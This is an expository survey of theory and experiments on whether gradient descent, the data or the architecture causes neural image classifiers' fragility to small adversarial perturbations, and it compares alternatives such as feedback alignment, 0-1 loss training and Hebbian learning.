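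For the trained network, √(d/(c²m)) is about 3.5. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front, but the proof gives explicit values. The two parts of η are about 0.0001 and 0.0014, and the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones has a length of √(3,333 × 10,000), or about 5,773. Multiplying this length by the sum of the two parts gives a change of about 8.7, which is 2.5 times 3.5. The attacker therefore needs to change the input by less than 9% of its length.

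The difference grows with the input dimension. With a million entries per input and 333,333 examples, the robust network is guaranteed to withstand perturbations of size up to 250, while a perturbation of size 8.7 is still enough to fool the trained one.

The robust network also helps answer the second question, whether the flaw goes away when only the method changes. Its parameters come from a formula that copies each training example into one neuron, so the formula is a crude training method. In a network with at least 3,333 neurons, the formula and gradient flow can use the same data and architecture and differ only in how they set the parameters. Gradient flow therefore causes the fragility here, relative to the formula. But the formula is little more than a lookup table, and it would be a poor way to train on photographs, which are far from at right angles to one another.

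The theorem also covers only attacks on the training examples, not on new inputs, and it permits few training examples. If the inputs point in random directions, the permitted number grows only roughly as fast as √d. Vardi and colleagues extended the result to larger collections in which only the examples with scores of exactly +1 or −1 must meet the conditions, but a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether those examples will meet them.

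Gradient flow also approaches its final direction very slowly. For linear classifiers, Vardi reports that the remaining distance generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log(T), where T is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside these limits. They trained networks by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on inputs with d entries, where d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and used up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for the largest inputs. A single change in the predicted direction, much shorter than √d, flipped the classification of every example on or near the margin, and these made up at least 92% of the data. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the limit on the number of examples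 comes from the proof technique. However, the labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn, and the researchers trained until the error was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than developers normally would.

### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed two of the limits. Its data come in k clusters, each scattered around a centre, and all the examples in a cluster have the same label. For example, pictures of cats and dogs might be clustered by breed but labelled only "cat" or "dog". The centres must be nearly at right angles to each other, but each cluster can contain many examples.

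With high probability, the networks that gradient flow reaches classify new inputs correctly, but the same small change fools them on nearly all of those inputs. This change depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. The researchers also constructed a network that classifies new inputs just as well and withstands changes of length up to √d/8. Gradient flow's implicit bias therefore explains both the accuracy and the fragility.

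Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the clusters are tight, this rule is also accurate, and an attacker can fool it only with a change comparable to the distance between clusters. This comparison is weaker evidence against gradient descent than the copying formula, because a nearest-neighbour classifier is not a neural network, so the architecture changes along with the training method.

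The theorem describes a trend as the dimension and the number of clusters grow, and gives little information about moderate sizes. For d = 10,000, with centres at right angles and a typical scatter of 0.01 per entry, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters. The robust network is then guaranteed to withstand changes of size up to 12.5. The formula for the size of the change that fools the trained network gives 39 times an unspecified constant, so the theorem does not establish a gap at this size. As the number of clusters grows, the change that fools the trained network shrinks relative to the robust network's guarantee, so a gap must eventually appear.

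### Networks that learn averages

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified what neurons learn on data of this kind when ordinary gradient descent takes a finite number of finite-sized steps from very small random weights. Each neuron for the positive class ends up pointing towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and each neuron for the negative class towards the average of the negative ones. The network learns something like "average cat" and "average dog" without separating the breeds.

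The axis example shows why small parameters favour averaging. A network can replace the 10,000 neurons with two. One holds the sum of the positive examples divided by 10,000, and the other holds the same for the negative examples. This network gives every training example the right score, and the squares of its parameters add up to 3, compared with 10,001 and 20,004 for the earlier networks. But each neuron now responds to thousands of directions, and an attacker can push along all of them at once, so any change along z with a length just over 1 flips the label.

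The theorem by Li and colleagues requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion times some constant. They chose this condition to simplify the calculations. They saw averaging after 100 steps in a simulation with ten clusters, 1,000 examples and only 3,072 dimensions.

Li and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds a robust network on the same inputs if the labels name the cluster. In the picture example, the developer would train the network to recognise breeds and then convert its answer to "cat" or "dog". Each neuron then learns one cluster centre, and the classifier withstands changes of a size proportional to √d, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness, because Li and colleagues constructed a fragile network that also fits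 them almost perfectly, but gradient descent's implicit bias leads to the robust one.

This result makes it hard to attribute the fragility to gradient descent alone. The update rule is the same in both cases, and the labels (with an output layer to match them) determine whether the network is fragile. A developer with enough information about the data could still use gradient descent and avoid this particular flaw.

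### Fragility before training

Vardi and colleagues summarise another group of proofs, which concern networks whose weights are random, as they are at the start of training. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham showed that small changes to the input can flip the output of random ReLU networks if each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues extended this result to two-layer networks in general, and Bartlett and colleagues extended it to a large family of networks with any fixed number of layers.

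A linear score with random weights gives the intuition. Suppose the input vector has 10,000 entries and a length of 100, and each weight is random, with a typical size of 0.01. The score is the sum of each entry times its weight. The positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a typical score of about 1. The weight vector also has a length of about 1, so changing the input by a length of 1 in the right direction is typically enough to reverse the score's sign.

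These results show that an untrained network may already be fragile, so gradient descent does not have to create the fragility. Training could still remove it, because training changes the weights, and the robust networks in the other proofs have weights that are far from random.

### A different response from each neuron

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept gradient flow and the coarse labels but multiplied each ReLU neuron's output by cos(angle)^(p−1), where the angle is between the input and the neuron's weights. This p is a setting of the network, unrelated to the p in the earlier theorem. With p = 1, the neuron is an ordinary ReLU. With larger p, it responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

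Suppose a class has six clusters with centres of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A neuron of length 1 that points towards their average has a cosine of about 0.41 with each centre. An ordinary ReLU outputs 0.41 for each, but with p = 3 the output is 0.41³, or about 0.07. A neuron that points at one centre outputs 1 for that centre in both cases.

The change also affects how the weights move early in training. With an ordinary ReLU, all the examples that activate a neuron pull its direction with equal strength, so the direction drifts towards their average. When p is 3 or more, the examples closest in angle to the neuron pull harder, and the neuron tends to move towards a single centre.

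Min and Vidal proved that, with K clusters in total, a change slightly longer than 1/√K fools the averaging classifier, while the classifier with separate centres withstands changes up to about 0.71. For ten clusters, 1/√K is 0.32, and it falls as clusters are added. Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these two classifiers, and supported this with a partial analysis and simulations with ten clusters. Li and colleagues later proved the half of the conjecture about ordinary ReLUs, in a slightly different setting where the second layer is fixed.

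If the conjecture about larger p holds, gradient descent and the ReLU together cause the fragility on these data, just as the waves and the jump together cause the Gibbs overshoot. Changing either gradient descent or the ReLU could then remove the fragility, and the ReLU is usually much easier for a developer to replace.

### Each optimiser has its own margin

Linear models are the clearest evidence against a general fault in gradient-based training. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) proved that for these models the right optimiser, architecture or regularisation (a penalty added to the error measure) is enough by itself to guarantee the greatest possible robustness. The right choice depends on how the size of the attacker's changes to the input is measured.

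For example, in the pictures with the bright corner pixel, the average cat and the average dog differ by 0.04 at each of 9,999 pixels and by 0.8 at the corner. Suppose a linear classifier trains on just these two average pictures, with brightness measured from the midpoint between them so that it needs no constant term. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that show where three gradient-based methods end up. Gradient descent minimises the length of the weight vector. An idealised form of Adam minimises the size of the largest weight. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, minimises the sum of the weights' sizes.

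| Method | Pixels that receive weight | Change per pixel needed to fool it | Length of change needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | All, in proportion to the difference between the pictures | 0.021 | 2.04 |
| Adam | All, equally | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| Coordinate descent | Only the corner | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the attacker may change every pixel by 0.05, gradient descent and Adam both produce fragile classifiers, and coordinate descent produces a robust one. If the attacker is instead limited to a change of total length 1, the ranking reverses, and no linear classifier for these two pictures withstands a longer change than gradient descent's classifier does. Whether that classifier counts as fragile therefore depends on how the attacker is limited. The theorems about two-layer networks are stronger evidence that gradient descent selects fragile models, because they measure the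 change by its length, and gradient descent gives the best linear classifier by that measure.

Gronich and Vardi extended the theory of other optimisers from linear models to networks with many layers. They proved that Adam tends towards a stationary point of a margin problem that measures the parameters' size by the largest one. For Muon, the measure is the greatest factor by which any of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. When they trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the choice of optimiser determined which margin became largest.

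The proofs assume that the step size shrinks over time and that the direction of the parameters converges. They also assume a smooth activation function. The ReLU is not smooth, because it has a corner at zero, but the experiments showed a similar pattern with ReLUs.

The 2022 fragility theorem does not automatically apply to these optimisers. Its first step, that each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, depends on measuring the parameters by the sum of their squares. The theorem would therefore not cover most large language models, which are trained with variants of Adam or with Muon, even if they had only two layers. This does not make Adam or Muon safer, and in the picture example Adam's classifier is slightly more fragile than gradient descent's by either measure. In their 2026 paper, Gronich and Vardi ask what the different margins mean for adversarial robustness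 and leave the question open.

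## Proofs that place the weakness in the data or the task

The theorems on implicit bias compare the network that gradient descent finds with a robust one that it misses. Other theorems apply to every learning method. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Only the last is a fault of the algorithm. If a theorem establishes one of the others for some task, replacing gradient descent would still produce fragile models. But every such theorem makes assumptions about the data or the model, and where these don't hold, the training method may still be the cause.

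### A small error region on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task in which a model has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The inputs are points in n dimensions, half at distance 1 from the centre and half at distance 1.3. Moving a point along its own sphere never changes the right answer, so if an attacker does this and the model changes its answer, the model has made an error.

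Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. The theorem limits the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error:

average distance ≤ roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of the curve lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a geometric result about how little a region of a given size can spread when it grows outwards. It shows that, for a given error rate, no model's errors can be farther on average from the rest of the sphere than errors that form a round cap.

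On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches down only to latitude 78.5°, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so any one coordinate is usually about 1/√500 = 0.045. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap that covers 1% of it reaches down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104, or latitude 6°. The attacker needs to move an average point only about 0.10 to get it into the cap, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. Better accuracy increases this distance slowly. With one error in a million, it is still only 0.21.

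Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, but their attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

The theorem explains why errors are close by, but not why there are any. A programmer could solve the task perfectly by measuring a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with 1.15. Gradient-based training can also succeed. Gilmer and colleagues tried a simpler network, which squares its hidden values, so its class boundary is an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid has 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. When the network was trained on new examples throughout, all 500 ended up in that range, but with only a million examples, 325 fell outside it. The network trained on a million examples had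 an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but adversarial examples still existed.

The researchers also started this network from parameters that made no errors at all. After 1,000 more training steps, adversarial examples had appeared, because training kept lowering the average loss while the worst-case loss rose. This result is evidence that the error measure contributes to the weakness. For the same task, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different way to build a classifier, using the graph of distances between examples. That classifier is nearly perfect even under attack and needs only a modest amount of data.

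### Pictures as points in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result that does not start from an error rate. A picture with n brightness values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For a random picture from that class, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its answer after some change of length ε is at least

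1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density of the class. It equals 1 if the pictures are spread evenly through the cube, and it grows as they become more concentrated. The proof again starts from an isoperimetric inequality. The other labels fill at least half of the cube, and nearly everything in a high-dimensional cube lies within a short distance of any region that large. The safe region that remains is small, and U limits how much of the class can fit into it.

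With 3,072 brightness values, the cube's diagonal is about 55 long. If U = 1, a change of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.97% of pictures, whatever the classifier. But if a class occupies a smaller cube, with half the range of brightness at each position, U is 2³⁰⁷² and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18.4. A change of that length, spread evenly, shifts every brightness value by about a third of the full range, which anyone would notice.

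Real pictures cluster together because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging the pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the best achievable robustness scales with the length of the pictures, so higher resolution gives an attacker no real advantage. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were still much more fragile on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. After adversarial training, robustness scaled in line with the theorem.

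CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has almost as many brightness values per picture as the digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Yet its classifiers were far more fragile than the digit classifiers with either kind of training, and Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the greater variety of the photographs had lowered the limit itself. They called the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of change.

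Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST another way, by constructing an error region that contains 1% of the digits even though the average digit is 6.59 away from it. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Errors therefore do not have to be that close at this error rate, and the training, the architecture or both could be responsible. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

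### One example for accuracy, dozens for robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not contain enough information to identify it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes of noisy inputs with d entries each. One class is centred on an unknown list of numbers θ and the other on −θ, and every entry has random noise added to it. They chose the noise so that a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. If an attacker may change each entry by ε, however, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least ½ × (1 − 1/d) when the number of examples n satisfies

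n ≤ c × ε²√d/log d

Here c is a constant. An error of one half is no better than tossing a coin.

For example, suppose each input has a million entries, the entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a typical size of 20. A classifier that uses one example as its list of weights labels about 99% of new inputs correctly. If an attacker may change each entry by 0.3, the more detailed version of the theorem shows that any algorithm with only that example has an expected error of at least 49.9%. Applying the same method to about 40 examples, with their average as the weights, is enough to bring the error under attack down to around 1%, so the flaw comes from having too little data.

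In the proof, the best estimate of the positive class after seeing the examples is a cloud centred on some point z, and the best estimate of the negative class is the same cloud centred on −z. With few examples, z is close enough to the origin that the attacker can subtract it from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on the origin, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker's change does not depend on the algorithm, so it works against all of them.

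A small difference in the data can remove the need for extra examples. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it again needs only one example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and a similar rounding step made robust training on MNIST work with far fewer pictures. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

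Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data, but a training method that generalises poorly would also produce it.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) limits this explanation. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for calculating how much data a learner needs. The paper proves that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which shows that robust learning can need extra data on a particular task where ordinary learning is unusually easy.

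### Robust classifiers that take too long to find

With unlimited time, a learner could attack every candidate classifier on the training examples and keep the one that withstands the attacks best. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But there may be far too many candidates to test, and they constructed a task for which no faster method exists within a broad class of algorithms.

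The class consists of statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data, each correct to within a small error, rather than from individual examples. A gradient is such an average, so stochastic gradient descent belongs to the class, along with most other common learning algorithms.

In the task, the inputs of both classes look like the same bell-shaped noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions, the values of one class cluster at certain points and those of the other in the gaps between them. The averages, spreads and many finer statistics still match those of ordinary noise. One additional entry identifies the class, since it is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other.

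An ordinary classifier can simply read that entry. But an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can disguise it, and a robust classifier has to use the hidden directions. The crucial step in the proof is that there are exponentially many sets of directions to choose from, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of them. The number of queries needed is therefore at least

2^(d^a), for some constant a > 0

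where d is the number of entries. A robust classifier exists, and a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information to identify it, but replacing gradient descent with another statistical query algorithm would not help to find it.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The task has a robust classifier that withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs.

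Both tasks are artificial, and the 2018 proofs give no reason to think that the classes in photographs are hidden in this way. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question was whether a similar result holds for natural data. Their theorem shows that a computational barrier is possible, which is much weaker than showing that image classifiers face one.

### Models too small to be smooth

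Another limit concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by a model's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. A model with a small constant is smooth, so small changes to the input cannot move its score much. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d entries each, they proved that

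Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and the amount of noise. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits them with an error below the noise level, and that its parameters are not extremely large. The inputs must also satisfy an isoperimetric condition, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

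That condition makes a smooth function unlikely to fit random labels. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters effectively contains about exp(p) different functions, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², almost certainly none of them fits all the examples. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, while an ordinary fit needs only about n.

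Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs with about 200,000 brightness values each. They guessed that the photographs vary in about a hundredth as many dimensions, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters for a robust network. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. For MNIST, the same reasoning gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, while experiments had found robust networks with roughly 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison "highly speculative".

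The estimate depends heavily on the isoperimetric condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves that for arbitrary data the guaranteed minimum falls to about √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough. For ImageNet that would be 14 million parameters, fewer than the robust networks already had.

Results from 2026 generalized the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it for two-layer networks without limiting the size of the parameters, though the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers some data with more frequent extreme values, under an extra condition on the model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from predicting numbers to classification.

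In these results, having enough parameters is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, so a large model may still not be robust. The results also concern the model's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while being almost flat on average, so a large Lipschitz constant does not establish that typical inputs have adversarial examples. A developer can also avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before the model fits the noise, which changes the training method but not the model's size.

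### The distance between real classes

If pictures of cats and dogs differed by less than an attacker is allowed to change, no classifier could be robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pair of training pictures from different classes in each of four image collections. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single brightness value.

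| Collection | Attacker's budget | Closest pair from different classes | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 86% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0% | 52% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3% | 63% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 8% | 82% |

The SVHN distance leaves out three images that are duplicates or very noisy. In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so perturbing both within the budget cannot make them identical.

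Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker can change each input by less than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs. The researchers concluded that current training methods, not the data, cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

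That conclusion is too strong, because the classifier in the proof has to know every possible picture of each class, and a developer has only a sample. Wide separation therefore shows that a robust classifier exists at these budgets, but finding one may still take too much data or computation. The test is also easy to pass, since even two photographs of the same cat will usually differ by more than 0.2 at some pixel. And the makers of the collections left out most of the ambiguous pictures that a deployed system would encounter.

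The accuracy figures show that training makes a large difference on the same data. Every method in the comparison used gradient descent, and the more robust ones mainly changed the error measure. But the figures came from a ten-step attack, so a stronger attacker might lower them.

### What people see

People are the best evidence that robust classifiers for photographs exist, because they easily recognise most of the altered pictures that fool a network. Schmidt and colleagues used this fact to argue against explanations based on geometric theorems that cover every possible classifier. Those theorems cover human vision too, so they cannot explain why networks fail where people succeed. But the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, since people also differ from networks in experience and brain structure.

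Subtle image changes designed to fool networks also shift people's judgements, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). The effect seems to depend on which network the attacker uses. According to *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Gaziv and colleagues found in 2024 that changes designed against ordinary networks did not affect people, but small changes designed against adversarially robust networks strongly disrupted human perception.

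Other experiments point to a weaker overlap between people and networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, but this doesn't show that they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

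Sometimes the limit on altering an image is loose enough for an attacker to change what the image shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust classifier for small photographs that stayed within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. One altered picture of a house looked like a road to both the classifier and most people. The attacker had arguably changed the right answer, so the fault lies in the test, although the result would count as a failure of the model on a benchmark.

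For ordinary networks, the mismatch with people is much larger. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the images that a network confidently assigns to a class with the natural images that people assign to it. The network's set has orders of magnitude more dimensions, so far more directions lead into it from any given picture. High-dimensional geometry may therefore contribute to the weakness through the regions that training creates, even though natural images occupy far fewer dimensions. In that case, the general theorems would not rule out gradient descent as a cause, but the architecture and the training data would be equally plausible.

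## Experiments that replace or alter the learning method

If gradient descent causes the fragility, models trained on the same data in other ways should be harder to fool. Several research groups have built such models and attacked them. The results depend heavily on the quality of the attack, because some replacement methods produce models with masked gradients, which defeat many standard attacks.

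### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five techniques on the MNIST digits. They used gradient descent to train a neural network and a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The other three were a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the margin), a decision tree (which classifies an image through a series of tests on single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The last two do not use gradient descent.

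The researchers made adversarial examples against one model of each kind and tried them on all the models. Depending on which model the examples targeted, the decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of them (87% of those made against logistic regression), and the neural network between 0.8% and 38%. The tree was the most fragile model in the comparison and was not trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent is not necessary for fragility. The task is also unlikely to explain the fragility, because the main attack changed each pixel by at most 0.25, less than half the smallest gap that Yang and colleagues measured between digits from different classes.

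However, the figures do not give a fair ranking. Most of the attacks changed the pictures by an average of 11.5%, but the attack on the tree changed them by only about 1%, and the researchers could not adjust it to match. The network's lowest error rates may reflect these smaller changes. The five techniques also produce different kinds of function, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the architecture.

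In another test, Papernot and colleagues trained five models with each technique on separate sets of digits. Examples made against one model fooled others of the same kind less often for trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers than for logistic regression. The researchers suggested that this apparent robustness could come from the lack of a usable gradient, in which case it would mostly reflect the limits of the attack.

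### Masked gradients

A classifier can remain vulnerable even when its gradient is zero. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier outputs only the word "cat" or "dog", not the score behind it. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the word, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. But shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the right direction still changes the output from "cat" to "dog".

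*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. Part of the calculation may have no usable slope, as in this example. The defence may add randomness, so the gradient differs each time. Or the calculation may have so many stages that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers developed ways around each type.

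*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack that needs no gradient from the model, only the labels it outputs. The attack finds an altered picture on the border between two labels, uses the labels of nearby points to estimate which way the border faces, moves in that direction, and then returns to the border. Repeating these steps brings the altered picture closer to the original.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of gradient masking is that attackers who cannot see inside the model succeed where attackers with full access fail. Full access should never be a disadvantage, so this result means the full-access attack was poor. Researchers also use a checklist of five common symptoms, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can pass the checklist and still have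 masked gradients.

### Training with random feedback

Developers normally train a multilayer network with backpropagation, which computes the gradient by passing the error backwards through the same weights the network used to produce its answer. Neuroscientists know of no way for the brain to do this. Feedback alignment instead passes the error back through fixed random weights. The resulting updates only roughly approximate the gradient, but the forward weights adapt during training so that the updates become useful.

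Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, reported that under attack on MNIST, a network trained with feedback alignment had an accuracy of 98%, compared with 0.03% for a network trained with backpropagation.

The details show that the attack failed. Accuracy stayed around 97% even when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same plain grey. A classifier has to give all those grey pictures the same label, so its true accuracy against such an attacker can be no higher than about 10%.

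Akrout's attack computed its direction with the random feedback weights, although an attacker who knows the network could get the true gradient from the forward weights. Akrout suspected that the feedback gradients were too inaccurate for a successful attack, but still described the robustness as real. Adversarial examples made against the backpropagation network also fooled the network trained with random feedback, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. The gap between the two networks was smaller on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

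Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) followed up with *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, which added two attacks that use no gradient. They tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Gradient-based attacks again barely affected the networks trained with random feedback. But these networks were no more robust than those trained with backpropagation against the Square attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack. They did better than the backpropagation networks against the other attack, which changes one to five pixels by any amount. The researchers ran both attacks on only 500 pictures, so the tests could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

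### Counting mistakes instead of following a slope

The 0-1 loss counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. Gradient descent cannot minimise it, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. In *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) used coordinate descent instead. Their program repeatedly takes a random sample of the training pictures, tries changing a random selection of weights one at a time, and keeps the change that removes the most mistakes.

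The researchers trained models to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and then attacked them, with a budget of 0.0625 per pixel:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under an attack on the model itself | On examples made against the gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0-1 loss | 81.1% | 0.8% | 43.5% |
| Two layers, 0-1 loss | 84.2% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 88.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% (the same attack) |

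The linear model gives the clearest result in this group of experiments. Coordinate descent produced a linear classifier about as fragile as the gradient-trained network. Masked gradients don't hinder an attack on a linear classifier, because an attacker who knows its weights can tell from them the best direction to change each pixel. A test that used only the examples made against the network would have missed the linear model's fragility, since the model withstood many of them.

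The two-layer model looks far more robust, but the direct attack on it was probably weak. Examples made against the gradient-trained network reduced the two-layer model's accuracy slightly more than the direct attack did. On MNIST the difference was much larger, with accuracy at 42.3% on those examples and 69.5% under the direct attack. Xue and colleagues acknowledged that their direct attack might not be the most powerful one.

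The same researchers tried HopSkipJump, an attack that needs no gradient, in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020). On four randomly chosen pictures, the attack needed an average change of 0.14 per pixel to fool the two-layer 0-1 model and 0.063 to fool the ordinary network. The 0-1 model therefore kept some of its advantage, although one of the four pictures showed none. The test covered only these four pictures and one other, and each prediction was a majority vote among 100 small networks.

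The 0-1 network's neurons also output only +1 or −1, so the architecture could explain some of the difference. On the fifth picture, the researchers also tested a gradient-trained network with similar neurons but weights limited to two values. It failed at a change of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the 0-1 network and 0.03 for the ordinary one. This hints that the training matters more than the neurons, but a single picture is very little evidence. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), a network with random filters and the same kind of neuron scored 51% on adversarial examples, while three trained networks scored from 46% to 58%.

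### Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, built a network on this principle in which 2,000 neurons compete to respond to each picture. After each picture, the weight w between an input x and a neuron changes by

η × y × (x − u × w)

where η is the step size, u is the neuron's weighted sum of its inputs, and y is its share of the total response. The neurons that respond most strongly therefore move closest to the picture. Moraitis and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about the data, each neuron settles on the average of one group of similar inputs, such as one way of writing a 4. The learning uses no labels. A second layer, which the researchers trained with labels and Adam, then turns the neurons' responses into a digit.

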